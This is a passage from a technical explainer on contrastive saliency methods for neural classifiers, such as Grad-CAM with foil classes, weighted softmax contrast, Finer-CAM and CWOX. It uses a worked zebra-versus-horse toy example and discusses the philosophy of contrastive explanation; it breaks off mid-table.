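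The difference matters when people draw conclusions from the map. AlRegib and Prabhushankar write that without the dog the network would have based its decision on the cat. That may well be true, but the calculation never uses the tiger cat logit, so testing the claim requires removing the dog and looking at the new prediction. They also discuss a cross-section of underground rock that a network had classified as containing a fault. The second map marked layers of the "horizons" class, from which they infer that the network would otherwise have predicted horizons. But evidence against one class need not favour a particular rival. It can even be part of the object itself, like the plain hide of the quagga-like animal, which would disappear if the animal were removed.

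AlRegib and Prabhushankar describe the three answers together as a complete explanation. But the first two are the positive and negative parts of a single map, so only the third involves another class.

### What the loss gradient contains

For a foil $Q$, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the foil's probability. Writing out the softmax gives

$$J_Q = -\log p_Q = -z_Q + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

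and the gradient with respect to any activation $A$ is

$$\frac{\partial J_Q}{\partial A} = \sum_{k \neq Q} p_k \left( \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial A} - \frac{\partial z_Q}{\partial A} \right)$$

So the loss gradient is a sum of comparisons between the foil and every other class, each weighted by the other class's probability, and the predicted class is only one term. If the predicted class's probability is close to 1, the sum is close to the gradient of the difference between its logit and the foil's. If the predicted class and the foil share nearly all the probability, the sum is a scaled-down version of that gradient, which looks the same after rescaling.

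The three-feature toy classifier is close to the second case, because elephant has a probability of only 0.035. With horse as the foil, multiplying the loss gradient by the features gives (−0.07, 2.86, −2.15), which is nearly proportional to the zebra-horse difference, (0, 4, −3).

The approximation fails when other classes have much of the probability. If a network gave zebra 0.4, horse 0.01 and all the other classes a combined 0.59, the other classes would outweigh zebra in the sum, and the map would mostly be an answer to "why not horse?"

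This could explain why the cat appears in a comparison between two breeds of dog. In the test by Selvaraju and colleagues, boxer and tiger cat had probabilities of 0.40 and 0.1. If the probabilities were similar in the bullmastiff experiment, the loss gradient would include the tiger cat logit with a weight of about 0.1. The cat raises that logit strongly and probably has much less effect on the difference between the two dog logits. Alternatively, the cat may lower the boxer logit more than the bullmastiff logit. A map of the plain difference between the two dog logits would help distinguish these explanations, because it excludes the tiger cat logit.

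Prabhushankar and colleagues also tried bullmastiff as its own foil, and the map highlighted the cat. When $Q$ is the predicted class, the sum contains only what favours the other classes over it, so the map can be read as showing what kept the network from being more confident.

In *Introspective Learning*, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022) trained a small network on handwritten digits to over 99% accuracy, gave it a 5, and computed the loss for predicting 0. In the last layer, the gradient was visibly different from zero only in the weights for 5, where it was positive, and in the weights for 0, where it was negative. This follows from the formula when the network is confident, but a thousand-class network given a photograph of a dog and a cat may be much less confident.

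The map also depends on the choice of loss. Prabhushankar and colleagues applied their method to a network that rates image quality with a single number, and asked why a picture scored 0.58 rather than 0.75 or 1. They used the squared error $(P-Q)^2$, where $P$ is the network's score and $Q$ is the foil. Its gradient is $2(P-Q)$ times the gradient of the score, so for a single score every foil gives the same map, apart from its size and sign. They reported different maps for 0.75 and 1, but their network rates small patches separately and they displayed the results without rescaling. A patch that scores 0.8 is above one foil and below the other, so its gradient has opposite signs in the two maps. The maps probably show which patches fall short of each score, but they don't show that the network used different features for each comparison.

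### Evidence for the contrastive version

Prabhushankar and colleagues supported their method with example images. For most of the 999 possible foils, the bullmastiff map looked much the same, marking the dog's face. It makes sense that "rather than golf ball" and "rather than minibus" should have the same answer. When the foil was boxer, the map marked the snout.

Other examples are harder to judge. For a "no right turn" sign with a stop sign as the foil, the map marked the bottom-left corner, whereas a person might have pointed to the missing letters. In their lecture slides *Visual Explainability in Machine Learning*, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2023) label this result "not human interpretable" and suggest that the shape of the edge there is enough to rule out a stop sign. This is plausible, and altering the edge would test it. However, Grad-CAM could hardly have marked the missing letters,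 because it multiplies weights by activations. A channel that detects letters contributes nothing where there are none, so their absence can only show up through some other pattern that is present.

In 2022, AlRegib and Prabhushankar wrote that no specific measures existed for evaluating counterfactual or contrastive maps. Their survey of methods lists only direct inspection by people as an evaluation of the loss-gradient version. They also report that networks became about 4% more accurate on noisy images when a second, small network took contrastive gradients as input. But *Introspective Learning* takes those gradients with respect to the last layer's weights. With the usual loss, the gradient for each class is therefore the same list of features multiplied by a single number, $p_k$, or $p_k - 1$ for the foil. These gradients can help a second network without identifying the features that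 separate two classes, so the accuracy gain is weak evidence about the quality of the heatmaps.

Better evidence comes from a method that uses the difference between logits directly. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, started from a photograph of a blue grosbeak. The Grad-CAM map for its correct class was almost identical to the map for grandala, another blue bird. Unlike the matching LRP maps, these two were alike because the blue body really does raise both logits. Finer-CAM replaces the target logit with

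$$z_c - \gamma z_d$$

where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. The new map marked the wings, where the two species differ in colour.

To test this on many images, Zhang and colleagues masked the most highlighted pixels and measured how much more probability the target class lost than the most similar class. This "relative drop" takes the rival class into account, unlike the patch test that Gu and colleagues used for CLRP. The table compares Grad-CAM with its Finer-CAM version on two collections of bird photographs and one of car photographs.

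| Measure | Birds-525 | CUB-200 (birds) | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative drop, top 5% masked (higher is better) | 0.174 → 0.192 | 0.101 → 0.112 | 0.055 → 0.060 |
| Deletion, target class only (lower is better) | 0.079 → 0.076 | 0.024 → 0.024 | 0.024 → 0.024 |
| Localisation (higher is better) | – | 0.582 → 0.629 | 0.561 → 0.565 |

The relative drop rose by about a tenth on each collection. It also rose when the comparison was added to two other heatmap methods, and when 10% of the pixels were masked instead of 5%. The gain is modest but consistent. The deletion score barely changed, as one might expect of a measure that ignores the rival class. These results support contrasting similar classes, but they apply to the loss gradient only where it approximates the difference between the logits.

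By default, Finer-CAM sets $\gamma$ to 0.6 and averages over the three most similar classes, so its maps fall between those for "why zebra?" and "why zebra rather than horse?". In the toy classifier with $\gamma = 0.6$ and horse as the only rival, body shape still gets 1.6, and it drops to zero only when $\gamma = 1$.

Zhang and colleagues subtract before removing negative values, which gives a different result from subtracting two finished Grad-CAM maps. In the 2 by 2 example, the stripes contribute 3 to zebra and −1 to horse, a difference of 4. In the finished horse map, the −1 has become 0, so subtracting the finished maps gives only 3 and loses the evidence against horse. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, avoid this loss by subtracting HiResCAM maps that keep their negative values.

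## Contrast with all other classes through the softmax

Someone who asks why a network predicted a class may have no particular alternative in mind. Wang and Wang therefore compare the target class with all the others at once, giving the most weight to those with the highest predicted probabilities.

Their first example is a seabird photograph from CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species. The network gave northern fulmar a probability of 0.731 and black-footed albatross 0.221. The Grad-CAM maps for both species highlighted the bird. Wang and Wang kept the negative values that Grad-CAM normally sets to zero, and blurred the pixels that were negative in the albatross map. If those pixels were evidence against albatross, blurring them should have raised its probability, but it fell below 0.05. When they blurred the pixels that were negative in their contrastive map, albatross rose to 0.835 and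 fulmar fell to 0.002.

Their explanation is that most of the bird counts towards both species but counts more towards fulmar, which a map of the albatross logit can't show. (The paper labels the bird an albatross. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, say that the label is wrong, so the network may not have made a mistake.)

### Two classifiers that always agree

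The toy classifier shows why a single logit is a poor target for explaining a prediction. Suppose someone adds 3 to every class's weight for plain hide.

| | Zebra logit | Horse logit | Elephant logit | Zebra probability | Plain hide's contribution to zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0.705 | −1 |
| After adding 3 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 0.705 | 2 |

All three logits rise by 3, and the softmax probabilities don't change because the rise is the same for every class. In another photograph the rise would be 3 times the value of plain hide, again the same for every class. The two classifiers therefore give identical probabilities for every input, yet plain hide is evidence against zebra in one and for zebra in the other. Its contribution to the zebra logit minus the horse logit is −3 in both.

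Wang and Wang use this as a sanity check for explanations of a classification. The new attribution, (4, 3, 2), still correctly accounts for the new zebra logit of 9, but we can't infer the prediction from that logit without comparing it with the others.

The problem arises even in a two-class network. Such a network can have a single output, which a sigmoid turns into a probability, or two outputs followed by a softmax. Wang and Wang prove that, under training by gradient descent, the difference between the two outputs' weights in the softmax design is equivalent to the single set of weights in the sigmoid design. An explanation of just one of the two outputs would depend on an arbitrary design choice.

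Classifiers in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, usually leave out the final softmax, which makes it easy to explain the logit by accident. People often apply methods proposed for the probability to the logit instead, and Wang and Wang note that popular explanation tools do the same.

### Three ways to combine the rivals

To get a contrastive attribution, one can subtract some combination of the rivals' contributions from zebra's. Mean contrast subtracts their plain average, while max contrast subtracts only the contributions of the strongest rival. Wang and Wang propose weighted contrast. If $\phi_i^t$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to the logit of target class $t$, then

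$$\phi_i^{\text{weighted}} = \phi_i^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s\, \phi_i^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{z_k}}$$

Each $\alpha_s$ is a rival class's share of the probability not assigned to the target class. SGLRP divides its penalty among the rivals in the same shares. When the target is zebra, the shares are 0.88 for horse and 0.12 for elephant.

| Explanation of zebra | Body shape | Stripes | Plain hide | Sum |
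|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 3 | −1 | 6 |
| Mean contrast | 1 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 2 |
| Max contrast | 0 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Weighted contrast | 0.24 | 3.88 | −2.88 | 1.24 |

Adding 3 to the plain-hide weights leaves all three contrasts unchanged, because the weights on the rivals sum to one. The sanity check therefore rules out the logit but doesn't distinguish among the contrasts.

Wang and Wang have another reason for the softmax weights, which is that they follow from the probability itself. The log-odds of the target class are

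$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = z_t - \log\sum_{s \neq t} e^{z_s}$$

and their gradient with respect to a feature $h_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h_i}\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial h_i} - \sum_{s \neq t}\alpha_s \frac{\partial z_s}{\partial h_i}$$

Multiplying this by $h_i$ gives the weighted contrast in the toy classifier. The gradient of the probability is the same expression times $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is 0.208 for zebra. So one backward pass from the probability gives the weighted contrast up to a scale factor, without computing a separate map for each of a thousand classes. This holds at least for methods that are linear in the gradient, such as Grad-CAM without the final clipping.

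Starting from the log-odds gives the same pattern without the factor $p_t(1-p_t)$. For confident predictions, this factor is so small that rounding errors can distort the map.

The gradient of the loss for predicting boxer is the gradient of boxer's log-odds times $-(1-p_{\text{boxer}})$. The map that Prabhushankar and colleagues used for "why bullmastiff, rather than boxer?" is therefore the weighted contrast for boxer with its sign reversed, apart from overall scale and clipping.

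### Why the contributions do not sum to the log-odds

The weighted contributions add up to 1.24, but zebra's log-odds are 0.87. The sum is zebra's logit minus the weighted average of its rivals' logits, or 6 − 4.76. The log-odds instead subtract $\log(e^5 + e^3)$, which is 5.13. The two amounts subtracted are related by

$$\log\sum_{s \neq t} e^{z_s} = \sum_{s \neq t}\alpha_s z_s - \sum_{s \neq t}\alpha_s \log \alpha_s$$

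The last term, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the rivals' shares, a measure of how evenly they divide the remaining probability. It is 0.37 here, which is the whole gap. Entropy is zero when one rival has all the remaining probability, and it reaches 6.9 when 999 rivals share it equally. Many rivals lower a class's log-odds even if none is strong, and weighted contrast does not assign this reduction to any feature.

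Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one, accounts for the change in log-odds exactly. Wang and Wang include it among the methods that their scheme covers. They argue that in a network built from ReLU layers without biases, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero equals gradient times input. That is true for a logit, because such a network's logits double when its input doubles. (Many real networks do have biases, so even this may hold only approximately.)

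It isn't true for the probability or the log-odds, because the rivals' shares change along the path. Horse and elephant start with equal shares when all the features are zero. Halfway along, the logits are 3, 2.5 and 1.5, and horse's share is 0.73. By the end it is 0.88. Averaging over the path therefore gives elephant more influence than it has in the finished photograph.

| Method and target | Body shape | Stripes | Plain hide | Sum |
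|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, log-odds | 0.24 | 3.88 | −2.88 | 1.24 |
| Integrated gradients, log-odds | 0.57 | 3.72 | −2.72 | 1.57 |
| Gradient times input, probability | 0.05 | 0.81 | −0.60 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients, probability | 0.14 | 0.88 | −0.64 | 0.37 |

The sum of 1.57 is the rise in log-odds from −0.69, where all three classes are equally likely, to 0.87. Integrated gradients more than doubles the contribution of body shape for either target. Subtracting finished integrated-gradients maps of the logits still gives the weighted contrast, but running the method on the probability explains instead how the network's output changes between an input with no information and this photograph.

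### Keeping only the evidence for the runner-up

To test the maps on many images, Wang and Wang fine-tuned VGG-16 on five collections of similar-looking classes. They used photographs in which the second most likely class, the runner-up, had a probability above 0.1. For each photograph, they kept the pixels with positive values in a map and blurred the rest, then blurred the positive pixels and kept the rest. They measured the runner-up's relative probability, which is its share of the combined probability of the top two classes. The next table gives the averages for Grad-CAM maps of the runner-up.

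| Collection | Unaltered | Positive pixels kept: logit map | Positive kept: weighted map | Negative pixels kept: logit map | Negative kept: weighted map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (birds) | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Aircraft | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 0.145 |
| Food-101 | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 | 0.317 | 0.085 |
| Flower-102 | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 | 0.369 | 0.110 |
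| Stanford Cars | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 | 0.405 | 0.102 |

On the birds, the logit map showed almost nothing about which regions favoured the runner-up, since keeping its positive pixels gave 0.406 and keeping its negative pixels gave 0.418. Both figures are probably higher than 0.290 mainly because blurring any part of a bird makes the network less sure. The weighted map clearly separated the two cases. The logit map did better on the other four collections than on the birds, but the weighted map outperformed it on all of them, and also when Wang and Wang replaced pixels with black or the average colour instead of blurring them.

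Eriksson and colleagues repeated the experiment on CUB-200 with their own code. Blurring the positive pixels of the logit map raised the runner-up from 0.288 to 0.461, while blurring those of the weighted map raised it to 0.759. They blurred the same number of pixels for both methods, so the difference isn't just due to one map having larger positive areas. XGrad-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM with different channel weights, gave similar results, with 0.504 for the logit map and 0.785 for the weighted map.

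In the reproduction, the ordinary Grad-CAM heatmaps had much larger negative areas than positive ones in every selected image, while Wang and Wang had claimed the opposite for non-contrastive methods. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the two papers displayed the maps differently, but the original paper doesn't describe its display procedure.

Eriksson and colleagues also found errors in another experiment. Wang and Wang had altered all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs very slightly, moving each pixel in the direction given by the sign of an explanation, and tested nine networks. Weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the accuracy more than the other explanations did. But the printed formula for capping the changes did not usefully limit them, and it used the original photograph's explanation at every step, so ten small steps would amount to one large one. The paper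 also gave the maximum change per pixel as 0.001, when Wang and Wang had used 0.003. With the corrected formula, Eriksson and colleagues found that weighted and max contrast raised the probability and accuracy, while the logit gradient and mean contrast mostly raised the logit.

They object that all these results measure the class probability, so a map derived from the probability should obviously win. I think this objection is nearly decisive for the ImageNet experiment. When each pixel can change by at most a very small fixed amount, following the sign of a quantity's gradient raises that quantity fastest. The experiment therefore mostly confirms that following each gradient raises the quantity it was computed from.

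The blurring test is less circular. Blurring changes large parts of a photograph, whereas a gradient describes the effect of small changes, so the weighted map could easily have failed. The test is fair evidence that the signs in the weighted map show which of two likely classes a region supports, but it can't show that users should prefer an explanation of the log-odds to one of the logit. Wang and Wang say this choice depends on the purpose, since logit maps located the object better in their experiments.

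There is less evidence that weighted contrast is better than subtracting only the strongest rival (max contrast). With max contrast, the maps for the top two classes are always exact opposites, so they contain no information about the third. Wang and Wang show a bird whose head supported both the top class, groove-billed ani, and the third class, shiny cowbird. The weighted map showed that the head favoured cowbird, but the max-contrast map did not. However, this comparison relies on example images, because the blurring test didn't include max contrast.

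The benefit also mostly disappears when one class dominates. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the blurring test on photographs where the runner-up had a probability below 0.1. The top class started with a relative probability of 0.985, and keeping its positive pixels gave 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the weighted map. Contrast still helped somewhat with the negative pixels, for which the logit map gave 0.442 and the weighted map 0.351. Someone investigating a confident mistake might do better to name the correct class as the foil.

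They also tried the method on a vision transformer. Most of its Grad-CAM maps made no sense, with or without contrast, probably because a transformer mixes information from distant patches of the image. A method that traces attention back through the layers worked better. With that method, contrast added detail when the model gave two dishes, such as pad thai and rice, about equal probability.

### Why the average rival changes so little

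*DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) compares three targets for Grad-CAM. Each is the class's logit minus either the mean of the other logits, their maximum, or the logarithm of the average of their exponentials (log-sum-exp). The averaging inside the logarithm only adds a constant, so the log-sum-exp version has the same gradient as the log-odds. Before clipping, it therefore gives the same map as Wang and Wang's weighted Grad-CAM.

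Piland and colleagues recommend the mean. They tested four ImageNet networks on 5,000 photographs, with maps scaled from 0 to 1. The mean squared error relative to ordinary Grad-CAM was less than 0.001 for the mean, 0.03 to 0.09 for the maximum, and 0.006 to 0.085 for log-sum-exp. They consider the close match an advantage because users can replace Grad-CAM and still get nearly the same maps. Wang and Wang saw the same similarity on bird images but considered it a failure of mean contrast.

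Wang and Wang say that positive and negative contributions from the other classes cancel, and that dividing by 199 shrinks the contrast further. The division can't be the reason, since the sum it applies to has 199 terms. The cancellation probably comes from training. For the usual loss, the gradient with respect to the last-layer weights of class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_c} = (p_c - y_c)\,h$$

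where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both the $p_c$ and the $y_c$ sum to one, so these gradients sum to zero over the classes. Ordinary gradient descent therefore never changes the average weight that the classes give a feature. This average starts close to zero when there are many classes with random initial weights, and weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, shrinks it further.

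If the average is exactly zero, the mean-contrast map is the logit map multiplied by $C/(C-1)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. For 200 classes the factor is 1.005, a difference too small to see in a heatmap. The toy classifier's weights aren't centred this way. Centring them changes zebra's contributions from (4, 3, −1) to (0.67, 2.33, −1.67), which are two-thirds of the mean contrast.

This makes the arbitrary shift less worrying for a network trained in the ordinary way. Its logit map is then close to an answer to "why this class rather than an average class?". Many of the other 199 species in CUB-200 look nothing like a seabird, so features that albatrosses share with fulmars still dominate the map. The logit map's low figures in the blurring test are therefore unsurprising.

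Researchers can also shift the average deliberately through training. Piland and colleagues fine-tuned networks for one epoch to make their heatmaps highlight the edges of the image, while trying to preserve the predictions. They measured how much each method's maps changed, again by mean squared error.

| Target | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single logit (Grad-CAM) | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
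| Minus the mean | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Minus the maximum | 0.120 | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.086 |
| Minus log-sum-exp | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.081 |

Subtracting the mean protected the maps well on three networks but not on ConvNeXt. This fits the idea that the fine-tuning hid a pattern in all the logits at once, which the subtraction then removed. Piland and colleagues' claim that their method is "not susceptible to passive fooling" goes further than their test, because they didn't train a network specifically to mislead the contrastive map. An attacker could still try to move the evidence around within each difference while keeping its total the same.

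### Choosing rivals that the network confuses

Softmax weights favour likely classes, but a likely class may refer to another object in the photograph. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a photograph of several musical instruments. ResNet50 gave cello a probability of 0.839, acoustic guitar 0.081, banjo 0.036, violin 0.021 and electric guitar 0.008. In a weighted contrast for cello, violin would have only 13% of the weight, although it is the obvious alternative label for the same instrument. The three guitar-like classes would have about 78%, so the map would mostly show where the cello is.

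Their method, CWOX, first groups classes that the network tends to confuse into clusters. To do this, it lists the top classes for each training image and puts classes that often appear together in the same cluster. For the instruments, this gives one cluster with cello and violin and another with the two guitars and the banjo. CWOX then computes a heatmap that contrasts the clusters, treating each as a single class whose logit is the log-sum-exp of its members' logits. Finally, it contrasts the classes within each cluster, using only the region that supported the cluster. In the example, the lower end of the body favoured cello over violin, while the middle of the strings favoured violin.

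Xie and colleagues deleted the highest-valued pixels and tracked a score that is high when the target is likely and the other classes in its cluster are unlikely. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet50 and Grad-CAM, the weighted drop in this score was 0.082 for CWOX, 0.070 when they contrasted each class with all the others in one step, and 0.068 with separate maps. The order was the same with GoogLeNet and with RISE, which builds maps by hiding random parts of the image. The improvement is useful, but the score compares the target with the same rivals that CWOX chose for it, so the objection to Wang and Wang's test also applies.

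They also asked people to match two heatmaps to two class names. Among 60 postgraduates with machine-learning experience, accuracy was 0.83 with CWOX and 0.45, about chance level, with separate maps. Among 60 first-year students, it was 0.75 and 0.40. CWOX clearly made the two maps easier to tell apart. But people could do well on this task with maps that match their ideas about ambulances and police vans, whether or not the network used the same features.

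*CASE*, by Williamson and colleagues, takes the three classes that a network most often confuses with the target on a validation set. It averages their gradients and removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the direction of that average:

$$\gamma^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\gamma_u \cdot \bar\gamma}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

Here $\gamma_u$ is the target's gradient and $\bar\gamma$ is the average gradient for the confused classes. (The method also adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) Removing a direction differs from subtracting the confused classes' evidence. In the toy classifier, the average of the horse and elephant weights is (1.5, −0.5, 1.5), which happens to be at right angles to the zebra weights, so the projection removes nothing and the contributions are still (4, 3, −1), with body shape first.

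CASE also fails the sanity check that motivated Wang and Wang. After adding 3 to every class's weight for plain hide, the projection gives (2.62, 3.23, −0.08), so stripes now rank first even though the classifier's predictions haven't changed. This matters less if training has kept the weights centred, but CASE doesn't guarantee that its explanations depend only on the predictions.

CASE produces different maps for different classes. Williamson and colleagues compared the top 5% of pixels in the maps for a network's two most likely classes and tested whether the median overlap was below half. CASE passed on all four ImageNet networks, and Score-CAM, which scores feature maps by masking the image, passed on three. Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet, and failed there too when they took the map from the final normalisation layer instead of the last convolutional layer.

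Random maps would easily pass this test, so it needs a second measure. Williamson and colleagues removed the 5% of pixels that each method ranked highest. Removing CASE's pixels lowered the confidence in the predicted class about as much as removing Grad-CAM's did on every network, for example by 0.141 against 0.136 on ResNet. On VGG, LayerCAM and Score-CAM lowered it significantly more than CASE did. CASE's maps therefore find regions that affect the network's prediction, but the pixel-removal test, like the patch test for CLRP, doesn't measure the effect on the runner-up class.

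### Keeping every pairwise difference

Setpal and Liu show that for HiResCAM the freedom in the logits is larger than a single constant. One can add any pattern to the maps of all the classes without changing the predictions. With a 7 by 7 map, that means 49 arbitrary numbers. Their ContrastiveCAMs remove this freedom by subtracting the map of each rival $k'$ from the map of the target $k$. If $D_{k,k'}$ is the sum of the cells in one of these difference maps, then

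$$p_k = \frac{1}{\sum_{k'} e^{-D_{k,k'}}}$$

For zebra, the differences are 0 with itself, 1 with horse and 3 with elephant, which gives $1/(1 + e^{-1} + e^{-3}) = 0.705$. The full set of difference maps therefore determines the probability exactly, while a single logit map does not. The maps do so only if the last layer has no bias and each channel is averaged.

A thousand-class network has 999 such maps for each target, which is too many to inspect one by one. Setpal and Liu also define an average of the maps, which differs from mean contrast only in scale. The average loses the guarantee, because a cell that adds 1 to zebra's lead over horse and subtracts 1 from its lead over elephant gets zero even though it affects the probability. The average should also be close to the ordinary HiResCAM map in most trained networks, for the same reason as in DiffGradCAM.

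The experiments test a training method whose loss uses the difference maps to penalise any contribution from the background, so that the network learns to rely on the object. On Waterbirds, where test photographs can show a land bird by water or a water bird on land, accuracy on the unfamiliar combinations rose from 42% to 73%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell from 99% to 94%. But the contrast between classes can't explain the gain, because Waterbirds has two classes, and Setpal and Liu say that their maps coincide with ordinary HiResCAMs there.

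Results with more classes are more relevant. On the hardest version of a four-breed dog dataset, accuracy rose from 81.5% to 87.5%. On ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds, it rose only from 74.8% to 75.8%, but two earlier methods that guide training with heatmaps did no better than standard training. Setpal and Liu suspect that the arbitrary shift in those heatmaps is the reason. This is plausible, but the methods also use different losses, so training with the new loss on ordinary HiResCAMs would be a more direct test.

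### Giving each class a score of its own

The opposite remedy is to make each class's score meaningful on its own. In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh (2025) start from the same problem and point out that subtracting a large constant from all the weights can turn every positive contribution negative. They copy the network's classification head, the part after the last convolutional layer, and train the copy as a set of separate yes-or-no classifiers. Each has a sigmoid output, so adding 3 to its logit does change its probability. The original softmax head still makes the prediction, and the heatmap comes from the copy.

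Each yes-or-no classifier is trained on one class against all the others, so explaining the zebra classifier's output comes closer to answering "why zebra rather than not zebra?" than "why zebra rather than horse?" Oh and Noh also discard the negative weights when they draw the heatmap, so it doesn't show the evidence against the class, even though the new head gives that evidence a clear meaning.

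They tested the maps by multiplying each photograph by its heatmap and measuring how much the class score dropped. For Grad-CAM with ResNet-50, the average drop fell from 46.4% to 19.1% on birds and from 29.5% to 3.7% on cars. Most results on birds and cars improved, but for CAM, the older method that Grad-CAM extends, the drop on cars with VGG-16 rose from 31.5% to 43.6%. A low drop can be misleading, because a heatmap that highlights the whole photograph leaves it unchanged and gives a drop of zero. However, the share of car photographs whose score rose after the multiplication also increased, from 14.6% to 41.4% with ResNet-50, and a uniform map couldn't raise any score.

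The results for locating objects were more mixed. On ImageNet, the new head raised the share of photographs for which Grad-CAM found the right class and location from 37.0% to 44.7% with VGG-16. The share fell from 41.1% to 40.3% with ResNet-50 and from 34.6% to 33.7% with InceptionV3.

A larger problem is that the heatmap explains a new head that didn't make the prediction. The two heads share features but have different weights, so the new head could rely on a zebra's outline while the original relies on its stripes. A heatmap that fits the object better might then show only that the new head is easier to explain. One could check this by removing the highlighted region and measuring the change in the original head's log-odds.

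## A text classifier: why dentist rather than surgeon

Someone who names a single alternative doesn't need a way to combine all the other classes. Jacovi and colleagues study such pairwise choices in text classifiers. They begin with a short biography of a Dr. Ismaili, who has 25 years of experience, works with a medical centre, specialises in "Oral and Maxillofacial Surgery" and speaks English. We can ask why the classifier predicts dentist, why dentist rather than accountant, or why dentist rather than surgeon. Different words are relevant to each question. The title "Dr." and the medical centre could help to rule out accountant, but a surgeon would have both. The word "Surgery" might even count in favour of surgeon.

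Jacovi and colleagues also give an example from a real classifier, which labelled a story about a medical student "physician" when the correct label was "surgeon". They masked each word and each pair of neighbouring words in turn. Without a particular foil, the pair that affected the prediction most was "top medicine", but with surgeon as the foil it was "patients died". Surgeons study medicine too, so it makes sense that "top medicine" does little to separate the two professions. It's less clear why a patient's death should favour physician, but someone debugging the classifier now has a specific phrase to investigate.

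### Why the foil changes the answer

The idea that an explanation depends on a foil comes from philosophy. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine happened this year rather than in other years. The government's failure to store enough food may explain why it happened in India rather than in other countries. Both are causes of the famine, and the foil determines which is a good answer.

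Miller, whose survey introduced much of this work to AI researchers, goes further and concludes that people always ask for contrastive explanations, even when they don't mention a foil. He quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton, who held that people explain why something happened in one case but not in a contrasting one. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain that equally well.

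It is harder to say which causes answer "why P rather than Q?". On the simplest account, we explain P by itself and add that P ruled out Q. For a classifier, this would mean explaining the zebra logit and noting that only one class can come first. But the answer would then be the same for every foil, which Lipton considers a decisive objection.

The philosopher David Lewis distinguishes plain why-questions from contrastive ones in *Causal Explanation*. As Lipton describes Lewis's account, an answer to "why P rather than Q?" must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. Lewis once went to Monash University rather than Oxford. An invitation from Monash explains this choice, but his wish to see good friends does not, because he had good friends at both. Similarly, body shape does not explain the toy classifier's choice between horse and zebra, because it counts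 equally towards both.

Lipton objects that this condition is too easy to meet. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would no longer explain his choice, but it would still satisfy the condition. Lipton proposes looking instead for an actual difference, a cause of P with no counterpart on the side of Q. This works best for two separate cases, such as two patients of whom only one had untreated syphilis. He admits that it is less clear how to apply it to a single case, such as mercury that rose rather than fell.

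A classifier that scores one photograph is a single case of this kind. Zebra and horse have the same input and differ only in the weights the classifier gives to its features. Lipton leaves open what to say when several differences work against each other, and subtracting the logits provides an answer. Plain hide, for instance, cancels part of what stripes add to zebra's lead over horse. A second invitation would likewise appear as a negative contribution that cancels the first.

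Lipton also held that a contrastive question is sensible only if the fact and foil have a "largely similar history" (quoted in Miller). Otherwise they differ in so many ways that it is hard to know where to begin. "Dentist rather than surgeon" meets this condition better than "dentist rather than DJ". A classifier can compute either difference equally easily, but when the foil is very different from the fact, the answer is often just the features that identify the fact in general, as in most of the bullmastiff maps.

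Miller points out that naming a foil also shows which part of the model a person doesn't understand, and lets the answer leave out everything the fact and foil share. But people often leave the foil unsaid, and software may have trouble guessing it. Using "not-P" as the default doesn't help much because, as Lipton argued, explaining why P happened rather than not-P requires giving all the causes of P.

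Some philosophers deny that every why-question has a foil. According to Miller, Van Bouwel and Weber argue that people often ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, to see how it fits into the world, and that the answer is then an unbroken chain of causes. They think people ask contrastive questions mostly when something surprises them. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, describes a wider dispute. Some philosophers say that all scientific explanations are contrastive, and others say that none really are. A third position is that the two sides disagree only about language.

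For a classifier, both kinds of question have exact answers. The contributions (4, 3, −1) fully account for the zebra logit without a foil. The better reason to use a contrast when explaining a prediction, given by Wang and Wang, is that predictions depend only on the differences between logits.

### Projecting onto the difference between two classes

Jacovi and colleagues use RoBERTa, a language model that they trained further as a classifier. As in the toy classifier, a last linear layer turns its features $h$ into logits. To compare a fact with a foil, they subtract the foil's row of weights from the fact's and keep only the part of $h$ that lies along the resulting direction $u$:

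$$u = w_{\text{fact}} - w_{\text{foil}}, \qquad C(h) = \frac{u^T h}{u^T u}\, u$$

For zebra against horse, $u$ is (0, 4, −3). The photograph's features are (2, 1, 1), so $u^T h$ is 4 − 3 = 1, and $u^T u$ is 16 + 9 = 25. The projection is therefore one twenty-fifth of $u$.

| | Features | Zebra logit | Horse logit | Elephant logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
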